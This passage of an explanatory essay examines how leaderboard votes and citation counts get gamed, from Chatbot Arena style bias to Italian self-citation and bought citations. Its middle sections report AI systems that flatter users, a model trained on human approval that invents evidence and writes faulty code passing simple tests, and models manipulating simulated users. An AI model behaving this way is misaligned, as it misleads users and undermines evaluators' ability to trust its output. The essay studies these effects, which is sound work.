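| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the regression, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones, though this raw win rate partly reflects which models used a positive tone at the time. In the regression, a positive tone still helped and a neutral one hurt, but both effects were small compared with that of length, and emoji made almost no difference. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users asking for insults with prompts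 such as "Roast me". Grok-3 fell in the adjusted ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

LMArena planned to offer this version across the leaderboard, but the standard adjustment doesn't seem to include tone and emoji. Huang and colleagues, who modelled their own ranking on Arena's in October 2026, list only the original four features. They report that style control became the default view in May 2025. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment.

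### One score before and after

*RSI Arena* shows how style control can affect a close contest. All ten agents started from the same unfinished NVIDIA model, and voters also saw NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own finished version. In the first round, NVIDIA Instruct ranked first with an unadjusted score of 1,182, and the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra was second with 1,161. A 21-point lead means an expected win rate of 53%.

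With style control, NVIDIA Instruct lost 87 points and its rival lost 67, leaving them at 1,095 and 1,094. By the regression's estimate, style accounted for 20 of the 21 points that had separated them. Both scores fell because voters rewarded the two models' style and the scores always average 1,000, so the adjustment moved points from them to plainer models.

The second round is harder to interpret. Voters chose NVIDIA Instruct over the Astra-trained model about twice as often as the reverse, with 39 wins and 18 losses in 65 direct battles, but style control left their scores nearly equal, at 1,061 and 1,054. The adjusted scores are fair if the extra length and formatting didn't make NVIDIA Instruct's answers easier to use, but if they did, the adjustment understates its quality.

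### Bias or quality?

LMSYS acknowledged from the start that adjusting for length can also penalise quality. For example, a solution to a maths problem that works through each step is longer than a bare answer and more likely to be right. When such solutions win, the regression attributes part of the effect of correctness to length. The adjustment then lowers the score of every model that tends to show its working.

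*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA. After controlling for model strength and other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent had 19% higher odds of winning. This fell to 11% after also controlling for length, readability and vocabulary.

The rankings are very sensitive to such adjustments. On the live site in July 2026, turning on style control moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and a Mistral model from second to 28th. Many people will find the adjusted list more sensible because it better matches what they already believed about the models.

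Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't use votes. If formatting had been hiding the models' real ability, the ranking adjusted for it should match these tests better, but it matched all seven slightly worse. On the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation was 0.717 before adjusting for formatting and 0.703 after, and it fell to 0.635 when the adjustment also covered length and language. The differences for formatting could be due to chance, and the tests didn't cover some of the models that moved most, including GPT-5.3. The results don't show that style control makes a ranking worse, but they do undermine the easiest argument for it, that the adjusted ranking must be closer to the truth.

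Voters also seem to care whether formatting suits the task. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13% on coding prompts and lowered them by 6% on writing prompts. Bold text helped with explanations and advice but showed no clear benefit in translations, where it has little use. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts with simple keyword rules, so these figures are rough. If voters were responding only to how formatting looks, they should favour it on every kind of task. Adjusting for formatting with a single coefficient per feature penalises useful and useless code blocks alike.

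One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 45% among shorter answers, but by only 6% among longer ones. We would expect this if people wanted enough information and didn't care about length beyond that.

However, bold text raised the odds of winning by 30% when people voted after a single exchange and by only 7% when they had continued the conversation. This would be a clear case of attention capture if bold text catches the eye of voters who have seen little of either model, then loses influence as they get better evidence. But the difference could also arise because users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or read more carefully from the start.

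Style control also adjusts only for the features it measures. In the French data, a more varied vocabulary raised the odds of winning by 17%, a larger effect than bold text had in the same regression. Scale AI found that voters favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time, a version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from second to seventh. Arena's four terms include neither vocabulary nor loading time, so a developer who can no longer gain votes from headings can still try to gain them by changing either one.

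Even after the adjustment, answer length may still affect the scores. After the first round of *RSI Arena*, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to train it. The typical answer from the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens (about 45 words) to 508, and its adjusted score rose from 207 points behind NVIDIA Instruct to 35 behind. The original answers were too short for many questions, so much of this gain may reflect better answers. The adjustment may also have corrected too little for length, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

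The effects of style also vary between kinds of use. They seem fairly steady in Arena's ordinary text battles. The length coefficient was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, and LMArena (2025) reported little change in the style coefficients between April and July. But in August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard, where models search the web and show references in their answers. While it studied the difference, it made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking, without style control, the default there. A model's default chat and search scores therefore aren't directly comparable, because only the chat score controls for style.

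An experiment that removes an answer's formatting but keeps its words would show how many votes the formatting wins. LMSYS said in August 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting, and in September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such a trial. Length is harder to test because making an answer longer also changes its content, and even padding changes how quickly a reader finds the useful part.

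### Long papers and review articles

Longer papers also tend to get more citations, and review articles, which summarise the research on a subject, typically get many more than papers that report a single study. Field normalisation therefore compares a paper only with others of the same type. If research articles in a field average 20 citations and reviews average 60, a research article with 30 citations scores 1.5, while a review with 60 scores only 1.0. The impact factor doesn't adjust for this, so journals that publish mainly reviews have an advantage.

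Some of the extra citations that review articles receive reflect real usefulness, as do some of the extra votes for long chatbot answers. A good review can save its readers weeks of work. But authors also cite one review for convenience instead of twenty original studies. Normalising citation counts by document type removes both advantages, much as style control removes the benefit of both helpful and decorative headings.

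The two corrections rest on different assumptions. Field normalisation compares reviews with other reviews, without estimating how many citations a review would have received as a research article. Style control does make this kind of estimate, because it predicts how two models would fare if their answers had the same length and formatting. That prediction can introduce errors that a comparison within one group avoids. But sorting papers by type doesn't correct for length within a type, so a long research article keeps any advantage its length brings.

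Arena votes are better than citation counts for studying the effect of length, because both models in a battle answer the same prompt. A long paper and a short one usually report different research, and the long one may contain more experiments, which makes it harder to separate the effect of length from that of content.

Chatbot developers can also change the length of answers far more easily than researchers can write a review to attract citations. Writing a review requires reading the literature, and readers benefit from that work. On AlpacaEval, adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 14 points.

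## Votes for answers that flatter or look well sourced

An answer can also win votes by pleasing the reader or by looking well researched. When LMArena studied tone in 2025, one of its examples of a "very positive" answer was a reply to a user who asked which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The reply opens with "A very specific and delightful question!" and ends with a list of books and magazine archives. The compliment contains no information about the dog, and the list helps only if the user looks up the sources. If voters reward compliments and source lists anyway, developers can raise their models' rankings by adding more of them.

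### References that don't support the claim

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) published 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes collected in spring 2025, during the first seven weeks of Arena's search leaderboard, where answers come with references. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries, and only a fifth of their prompts asked for a simple fact.

Miroyan and colleagues added the number of references to the Bradley-Terry regression, much as LMSYS had done with length and formatting. The coefficient was 0.209, so if two models were equally strong, the answer with one standard deviation more references would win 55% of the time. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334.

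People might reasonably prefer answers with more references because they are a sign of better research. To test this, the team used a language model to split the answers from about 800 conversations into separate claims and compare each claim with the page it linked to. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of claims with a supporting page and 0.27 for the number with an irrelevant page, so voters seemed to reward irrelevant links almost as much as supporting ones. Pages that contradicted the claim had no clear effect, perhaps because there were too few to measure one. Some of the irrelevant pages were on roughly the right subject but didn't contain what the answer attributed to them, which is easy to miss even with the page open.

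This is a correlation, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Answers with more linked claims usually contain more claims overall, so voters may have liked the extra information rather than the links. An experiment that added irrelevant links to answers without changing their wording would separate the two effects.

In another part of the study, the team entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in ordinary text battles against a copy of itself that could search the web, and hid the links. Of 544 votes, 143 went to the version with search, 156 went to the version without it, and the rest were ties. On questions of fact, though, voters preferred the version with search (p = 0.012), so they could apparently recognise better information without seeing any references.

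Answers that linked to technology sites, blogs and social media got slightly more votes, while those that linked to Wikipedia got slightly fewer. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers, they found that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for news. If that explains the result, some voters considered whether a source suited the question.

### The GPT-4o update

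Developers also collect feedback from users inside their own products. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it was too sycophantic. The feedback came from ChatGPT users rather than a leaderboard, but OpenAI faced the same problem with judging answers by how much people like them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting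 sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the thumbs data was only one possible cause, since the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests specifically tracked sycophancy, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the favourable results over this vague unease, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

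OpenAI finished releasing the new version on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had seen problems with the model's behavior and changed its standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Besides flattering users, the model had been endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, which OpenAI considered a possible danger to mental health.

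A few experienced testers had noticed something the A/B test did not detect. A bigger test would probably not have helped, because the additional users would have liked the model for the same reasons as the first ones.

It is hard to say from this how much flattery helps an answer on Arena. One measure in OpenAI's A/B tests closely resembles an Arena battle, because users choose between two answers side by side. But a ChatGPT user may be asking for personal advice from a chatbot that remembers last week's conversation, while an Arena voter is comparing two chatbots they have no history with. To that voter, a compliment may seem insincere next to an answer that gets straight to the point.

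Arena's votes suggest a modest effect, since a positive tone helped much less than length in LMArena's study. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) drew on 241,768 battles from the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025. Voters again preferred a positive tone to a neutral one, and they strongly disliked tentative answers, which use phrases like "This might help". The share of positive answers rose from 12% in the 2024 period to 18% in the 2025 period.

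Voters' dislike of tentative answers is the more worrying result, because it is often important for users to know that a model is unsure. This dislike can't decide the rankings alone, since Gemini 4 Carbon, which seldom guesses, led the text leaderboard in November 2026. Tone is also only a rough guide to sycophancy, because both cheerful and solemn answers can either correct a user's mistake or agree with it. Neither of these studies measured how often models agreed with users who were wrong.

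### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model more accurate or just more convincing. They used small models that are now obsolete, but one experiment trained a model on Arena votes, so it bears directly on what those votes reward.

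In that experiment, a version of Llama 2 got a long passage and a question with two possible answers, then had to choose one and argue for it. Wen and colleagues scored the arguments with a reward model, a program that predicts what people will prefer, which they had trained on Arena votes. They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and gave them the passage and three minutes for each question.

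After the model was trained, the judges accepted its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that judges accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, the model often argued badly, sometimes starting in favour of one answer and ending in favour of the other. The trained model was more consistent, and when it invented evidence or quoted the passage selectively, people found it more believable.

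Differences in taste can't explain this, because the judges earned $3 for a correct verdict and only $1.50 for an incorrect one. Lack of time probably explains a good deal. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, so reading one in three minutes would mean reading over 1,200 words a minute. The judges therefore had to rely partly on the model's account of the passage, much as Arena voters do when they ask about an unfamiliar subject.

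Programmers had the same trouble with code. They had ten minutes per program and could run it, yet the share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9% after the model was trained. Training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people checking code tend to write simple tests. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the programmers thought of. Running the code probably helped the voters on *BigCodeArena*, but it is a weaker safeguard against a model trained on the kind of checks people make.

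Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled the judges far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore probably came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. If voters reward persuasive mistakes, a leaderboard will rank some models slightly too high, but a developer who trains on the same votes can end up with a model that makes more persuasive mistakes.

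### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a related pattern in competitions for an audience. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. Another language model, playing 20 characters, chose between pairs of messages, and the two models learned from the messages that most characters preferred. In a second version, the two models also learned to predict the characters' reasons.

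The largest gain was for Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5% of contests against the untrained model's posts. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% increase, but it amounts to about three more posts in a hundred. One trained model, for example, wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when its source reported at least 78. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm that El and Zou examined, although they had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, in which disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while the win rate rose.

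These figures also show that false claims were not the main reason for winning. Even if every additional false post had turned an even contest into a certain win, three such posts in a hundred would have added only about 1.6 points to the win rate, and the actual gain was 7.5 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of training for appeal, though they are still bad for readers.

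Simulated characters may not behave like people, so El and Zou ran one check with human judges. The judges compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training, and preferred the later ones in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred them in 55.9% of cases.

Models with high Arena scores might also be better at manipulating people. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, then had each model hold 1,000 short conversations with GPT-4o playing the user. A second copy of GPT-4o scored the models on 15 kinds of manipulation, such as excessive flattery and false urgency, for a total of up to 150 points.

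Four models averaged more than 30 points: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Yue and colleagues found Arena scores for 12 of the 13 models in May 2026, and all four were among the five that scored above 1,420. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the second-highest Arena score, 1,468, but manipulated users less than the other four did.

Arena voters saw none of these conversations, so the result doesn't show that they reward manipulation. Yue and colleagues treat the Arena score as a rough measure of general ability, and a more able model is probably better at pursuing whatever goal it is given. Their measure of manipulation is also rough. GPT-4o's scores correlated at only 0.46 with those of human judges, and its instructions were to award points for even faint signs of a strategy. The results also depend on the goal. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objective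 information and the user's independence first, it used emotional blackmail much less and tried less to make users dependent on it. A model can also do well with voters without scoring high on this test, as GPT-5.4 did.

### Do voters read the answers?

Surge AI, which sells human evaluation of AI models, blames bad votes on Arena's users, who it says skim the answers for two seconds, don't check facts and click on whichever looks more impressive. Its evidence includes the chat-tuned version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena, and a review of 500 votes in which the company disagreed with 52%. In one of these, the user voted for an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The areas are about 64 and 117 square inches, so batter for the larger pan would overflow the smaller one.

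Surge AI has a commercial interest in this argument, since companies that distrust free votes may pay for its judges instead. The cake pan example is damning all the same. The 52% is harder to accept as a general error rate. If every vote and every review named a winner, a voter flipping a coin would agree with the reviewer half the time, so Arena's voters would be no better than a coin. (Ties change this baseline, so the figure depends on how the company handled them.)

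Other evidence suggests the votes aren't that poor. When three experts reviewed 100 votes from Search Arena, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. With so few votes, the margin of error is at least 9 points either way, but even the bottom of that range is above 50%. Random clicking would also give every model about the same score, but Arena's scores differ by hundreds of points. Caoui also found that voters tend to favour models that do well on standard tests.

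Huang and colleagues checked whether voters on *RSI Arena* were paying attention. They counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, and they removed other suspicious votes. In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed, and in the second, 1,319 of 1,444. Hasty voting was therefore common enough to matter at first, but most people took longer than two seconds. They also added some battles in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102 such checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second.

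Many of these voters were attending a conference on language models, so they were probably more careful than the general public. The off-topic test is also easy, because someone can see in seconds that an answer about gardening doesn't belong under a question about tax. Finding a wrong date in a good answer about tax takes much longer. *RSI Arena* shows that people looked at the answers, but not that they checked any facts.

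*SciArena* (2025) describes a similar site where researchers vote on answers about the scientific literature. Three members of the site's team reviewed 50 votes each and judged them reliable. This result counts against the idea that voting online makes people careless, although the team was checking its own site and its voters know far more about the questions than most people do.

Voters on a general site might not check answers much because even reading them may take longer than voters spend on a judgement. Wen and colleagues suggest that anonymous users often spend about one minute. At 240 words a minute, reading two answers of 200 words each, the average in Arena's early data, takes about a minute and 40 seconds. Caoui found that answers were about twice as long in 2025 as in 2024, and reading two 400-word answers would take over three minutes.

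More time wouldn't always help voters choose the better answer. The software engineer Sean Goedecke asked two Arena models about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and got two long, detailed answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, he says he has no idea which was better. He argues that this happens more often as models improve, because people can easily spot a model that gets confused but struggle to compare two that know more than they do. Surge AI's claim that voters miss factual errors is stronger than its claim that most of them barely look at the answers, which is probably wrong.

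### Pleasant answers and lasting usefulness

Arena's researchers have a good reply to some of this criticism. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that people care about how a chatbot says something as well as what it says. A beginner may give up on a correct but curt explanation of an error message and fix the program with a patient one, which makes the patient answer more useful to that user even though both contain the same facts.

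Caoui's study uses Arena votes to infer what people want, then estimates how much more value users got from the chatbots available in July 2025 than from those of a year earlier. For the average user, 61% of the improvement came from more capable models, and the rest from things like tone, readability and formatting. Capability's share rose to 71% for coding, but was only a little over half for practical advice.

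However, the calculation counts every vote as a real benefit to the voter. When someone chooses a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the method records a gain from better tone. The result is good evidence that votes respond to ability, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining 39% benefited users.

Whether voters should still prefer an answer once they know why it appealed to them depends on the feature. People who learn that an answer's references don't support its claims no longer have a reason to prefer it for its references. Clear writing still helps a reader who knows why it is appealing. Praise falls in between. Someone who shares a first poem may want encouragement and know that the chatbot is being kind, but someone about to quit a job because of a bad business plan needs to hear what is wrong with it.

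In the second case, the user might rate the flattering answer highly that evening and regret it a month later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the failed update, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. An Arena vote is the same kind of feedback. The models change after every vote, so voters never find out whether a compliment that pleased them once would irritate them by the twentieth time.

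Goedecke thinks this is why some models do better on Arena than among people who use them for work. Someone comparing two answers just for the sake of it may be swayed by the longer and friendlier one, but a person who has to fix a program by the end of the day will soon go back to whichever model fixes it.

Tracking which chatbots people use over several weeks would reveal some of these mistakes, but habits can mislead too. Caoui notes that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after releasing GPT-5 because many users still preferred the older model's style, even though the new one was more capable. First impressions can't explain a preference that lasted through months of use. Some of these users may have found GPT-4o easier to work with, and others may have grown attached to a chatbot that tended to agree with them. A count of return visits wouldn't distinguish these groups, so a developer would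 also need to know about outcomes, such as whether the advice worked and whether users were glad they had taken it.

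## Self-citation when careers and journals depend on the count

Scientists can raise their own citation counts by citing their earlier papers, whereas chatbot developers have to win votes from strangers. Scientists often have good reasons to cite themselves. Most build on their own earlier results, and someone who reuses an old method without citing it may be accused of self-plagiarism. Self-citation becomes gaming when the cited paper contributes nothing to the new one. A reference list doesn't show why an author cited each paper, so researchers have looked at what happens when citations suddenly become more valuable.

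### Promotion thresholds in Italy

Citations became much more valuable to Italian academics after a university reform in 2010. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) describes the new rules, which required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to get a national accreditation. In the sciences and engineering, candidates usually had to pass thresholds on two of three measures: journal articles, citations and h-index. In the first round, in 2012, each threshold was the median for people who already held the rank. An aspiring full professor therefore had to outscore half of current full professors on two measures before a committee would consider the application.

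The counts included self-citations, so the author in the earlier example could raise their h-index from 4 to 5 just by citing the right papers of their own in two new ones.

Baccini and colleagues looked for a response across the whole country by calculating "inwardness", the percentage of citations to a country's papers in which the citing and cited papers have a country in common. It includes citations by researchers to their own work and to their compatriots' work, so it should also rise if people form citation clubs, whose members agree to cite one another.

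Between 2000 and 2008, Italy's inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points, about as much as Germany's and France's. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.3 points, compared with 5.5 in Germany and an average of 3.6 across the other ten countries in the study. Italy reached 30.7% in 2016, the highest of the European countries, and had the largest rise in 23 of 27 subject areas.

The acceleration began around 2010, slightly before the new rules took effect. The rules could still have contributed, because the figure for 2010 covers citations to papers published that year, and most of those citations came later. An author who started gaming the count in 2013 by citing their own older papers would raise the figures for several earlier years.

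Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions*, studied individuals instead, following 866 professors in four fields from 2002 to 2014. One field, applied economics, served as a comparison because its promotion rules had no citation thresholds. Self-citation increased strongly among assistant professors, associate professors and less-cited scientists, who had the most to gain. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, call this approach rigorous but object that the study covered only three of the 109 fields with citation thresholds.

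### Collaboration, output or gaming?

International collaboration can raise inwardness without any gaming. If an Italian and a French researcher write a paper together, a later citation from an entirely French paper counts as a self-citation for Italy as well as France. Baccini and colleagues reply that Italy's collaboration rate did not rise unusually and ended up the lowest among the European countries they studied. They also consider whether Italian researchers had moved into narrower specialties, where fewer other people's papers are relevant. They have no direct evidence against such a shift, but it would have had to happen in most fields at once, only in Italy, just as the rules changed.

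Abramo and colleagues point out that Italy's inwardness also rose more than any other country's in the arts, humanities and most social sciences, where the promotion rules used no citation counts. In physics, where citations did count, Italy did not have the largest rise. A separate national research assessment also relied on citations, which may have spread the incentive more widely, and the database covers Italian humanities research poorly. Still, a rise in fields without the citation thresholds weakens the case that the thresholds caused it.

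Output also affects self-citation, because authors with more past papers have more of their own work to cite. Abramo and colleagues followed 15,037 Italian professors in fields with citation thresholds and counted only citations by authors to their own work. These professors published 23% more papers in 2013–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the average professor's self-citations per paper rose by 20.9%. After adjusting for past papers, co-authors, range of subjects, the existing trend and other factors, Abramo and colleagues estimate a rise of 9.5%.

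More than half of the raw increase therefore disappears, but the rest is hard to put down to output. It also varied with what people still had to gain:

| Position after the first round of accreditation | Adjusted change in self-citations per paper |
|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors without accreditation | +15.0% |
| Full professors | +9.9% |
| Assistant professors with accreditation | +4.2% |
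| Associate professors with accreditation | +3.3% |

Accredited associate professors had already qualified for the top rank, and their self-citation rate rose least. Full professors had no promotion left to seek, but those who wanted to sit on the committees also had to pass thresholds. Before the reform, accredited associate professors already cited themselves about 25% more than the unaccredited group did, after the same adjustments, so that group may simply have had more room to catch up.

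The increase in self-citation was spread across many professors. Only 22 of 14,259 had an extreme jump, though 41% had no increase at all. Some of those who cited themselves more may have been gaming the count, and others may have become more careful to credit their own work once it mattered. Abramo and colleagues say their data can't separate the two.

A rise of this size also explains little of the increase in inwardness. Abramo and colleagues mention a Norwegian study in which self-citations made up 11% of all citations. If the Italian share was similar, a 9.5% increase in self-citations would add about one percentage point to inwardness, but Italy's rise exceeded the average of the other countries by 4.7 points. Citation clubs could account for some of the remainder, and so could innocent changes in which papers Italians read and cite. There is good evidence that the reform made individuals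 cite themselves somewhat more, but much weaker evidence for clubs across the country.

D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) reject this account in *The false myth of the rise in self-citations*. They compared Italians on a list of the world's 100,000 most-cited scientists with their foreign peers and found no significant problem of self-citation. But scientists on the list can probably pass a median threshold without citing themselves more, so the finding is compatible with a rise among the less-cited scientists whom Seeber and colleagues studied.

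### How editors raise an impact factor

Journals can gain from self-citation even more easily than authors, because the impact factor counts only two years of papers. The journal in the earlier example had 300 citations to 100 recent items, which gave it an impact factor of 3.0. If it publishes 50 papers a year and each new one adds a single citation to the journal's papers from the previous two years, the total rises to 350 and the impact factor to 3.5.

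The size of the journal makes no difference. If it publishes N papers a year and each adds k such citations, the impact factor rises by

kN / 2N = k/2

One extra citation per paper therefore adds half a point to the impact factor of any journal of steady size. That is a 50% increase for a journal at 1.0, but less than 2% for one at 30. Fong and Wilhite (2017), in *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, expected lower-ranked journals to be more tempted for this reason, and because they have less reputation to lose.

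In a 2012 article in *Science*, Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong examined coercive citation, in which an editor uses their considerable power over authors waiting for a decision to get citations. According to *Coercive Self-Citation* (2012), they defined it as a case where the editor only tells the author to cite the editor's own journal, without saying that the paper lacks relevant references and without suggesting any particular articles, authors or body of work. An editor who points out a missing study is doing the job properly, even if the editor's own journal published it.

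Wilhite and Fong received nearly 7,000 survey responses from researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business. *When journal editors coerce authors to self cite* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2012) reports that one in five described being coerced by editors to cite the editors' own journals, and 86% thought such coercion inappropriate. Even so, *Coercive citations in academic journals* (Masip, 2012) reports that 57% said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to a journal with a reputation for coercion. A journal with that reputation can therefore gain citations without its editor having to ask again.

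The survey relied on people's memories of the previous five years, and some respondents may have misread an ordinary request or blamed the wrong journal. They named 175 journals in total. A single accusation is weak evidence, but mistakes are less likely to explain why 49 people named the same journal.

In a comment under the Scholarly Kitchen article, one reader says a transport engineering journal accepted their paper, then twice asked them to cite more of its own recent articles, although they had already cited everything relevant. Nobody has checked this account, but the emphasis on recent articles makes sense, since citations to older ones wouldn't raise the impact factor.

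Fong and Wilhite later extended the survey to 18 disciplines, including medicine and engineering. According to *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, 14.1% of about 12,000 respondents had experienced coercion by editors. About one in ten of the academics contacted replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. If none of the non-respondents had experienced coercion, the true rate would be about 1.5%. In a survey of 220 researchers at an American environmental health institute, 22.7% said a peer reviewer had asked them to add unnecessary references to the reviewer's own work.

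Fong and Wilhite also mention citation cartels, in which a few editors recommend that authors cite articles from one another's journals. Suppose two journals like the one above each get their authors to add one citation to the other. Both impact factors rise from 3.0 to 3.5, but neither journal cites itself more than before, so someone checking only for journal self-citation would miss it. Wilhite told the Scholarly Kitchen that the 2012 survey had found no sign of such cartels and that self-citation would be much easier to coordinate.

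### Buying citations

A scientist who doesn't want to write papers or persuade editors can buy citations. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*) tested this on Google Scholar, a free search engine that counts citations in academic documents it finds online. The researchers first asked academics at ten leading universities how they judged candidates for jobs and promotion. Most said they considered citations, and over 60% of those got the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 people replied to more than 30,000 emails, so these shares are rough.

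The team then invented a researcher, had ChatGPT write 20 articles under that name and uploaded them to three websites that host papers without peer review. Google Scholar listed the researcher with 380 citations, all from these articles, and an h-index of 19. Twenty papers would produce these figures if each cited the other 19.

Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2012) had already exploited this weakness in *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*, adding 774 citations to their research group's papers with six fake documents. A cat called Larry had also become highly cited on the site by the time Richardson (2025) complained, in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, that the company still appeared to have done nothing about the problem.

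Next, Ibrahim and colleagues paid a company $300 for 50 citations to the invented researcher. The citations appeared within weeks, across five papers. Four of the papers ran consecutively in a special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry, though they discussed political questions about fake news. Other authors received blocks of identical citations in the same papers, so the company was probably filling several orders at once. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from ALPSP, an association of academic publishers, describes sellers who now offer packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations.

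*Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like a larger operation on ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers. One of the researchers found a nonsensical article that falsely listed them as an author. It led the team to five suspicious accounts, from which they collected 2,988 papers. About 1,000 of these seemed to exist to boost citations, while the rest made the accounts look respectable.

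Erdoğan and colleagues looked for papers with identical reference lists, which independent authors would hardly ever produce, and found 240 groups of them. One scientist had received 224 of 436 citations on the site from papers in these groups, and another had received 22 of 27. The team also ran the same search on almost 35,000 physics papers and found 309 groups, most of them very small. That is about 0.9 groups per 100 papers, compared with 8 per 100 from the suspicious accounts.

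Some of the matches may be false, because the team could collect only about a quarter of the references and citations, and the full lists may differ. The physics data also left out references to papers outside the collection, which probably created false matches there too, so the true contrast may be larger. But coincidence can't easily explain why one scientist would receive half of their citations from such papers.

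### Finding patterns in public reference lists

Investigators could find all this because citations are signed, public and mostly permanent. A citing paper lists its authors and the work it cites, so anyone can compare it with thousands of others years later. One paper that cites the same scientist 45 times might be a specialised review, but Ibrahim and colleagues found a scientist who received 45 citations from each of 45 papers in a single year, 2,025 in all. Arena's voters don't sign their votes, so outsiders can't trace planted votes in the same way.

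Members of a citation club can each have an ordinary self-citation rate, so the pattern appears only when someone counts citations across the whole group. Purchased citations come from other people's papers, so they aren't self-citations. To find them, Ibrahim and colleagues propose a citation concentration index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite a scientist at least n times. The scientist cited 45 times by each of 45 papers has an index of 45.

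A high index alone doesn't show much, since some Nobel laureates have one above 40. But famous scientists also get many citations from papers that cite them only once or twice. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore multiply the index by the share of a scientist's citations that come from the papers that determine it. If the index is 40 and those papers supply 10% of all citations, the adjusted index is 4. No Nobel laureate scored above 2, while four scientists from known publishing scandals all scored above 5. This is encouraging, but we can't estimate from four notorious cases how often the adjusted index would flag an innocent person.

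The public record also has gaps. Google Scholar lists the papers that cite an article but not the references inside it, so it is hard to notice that one paper has cited the same person 167 times. Uploaders can also delete the evidence. When one website removed the invented researcher's articles, their citations stayed on Google Scholar. Of the papers citing five suspicious authors, 32% had disappeared from the sites that hosted them.

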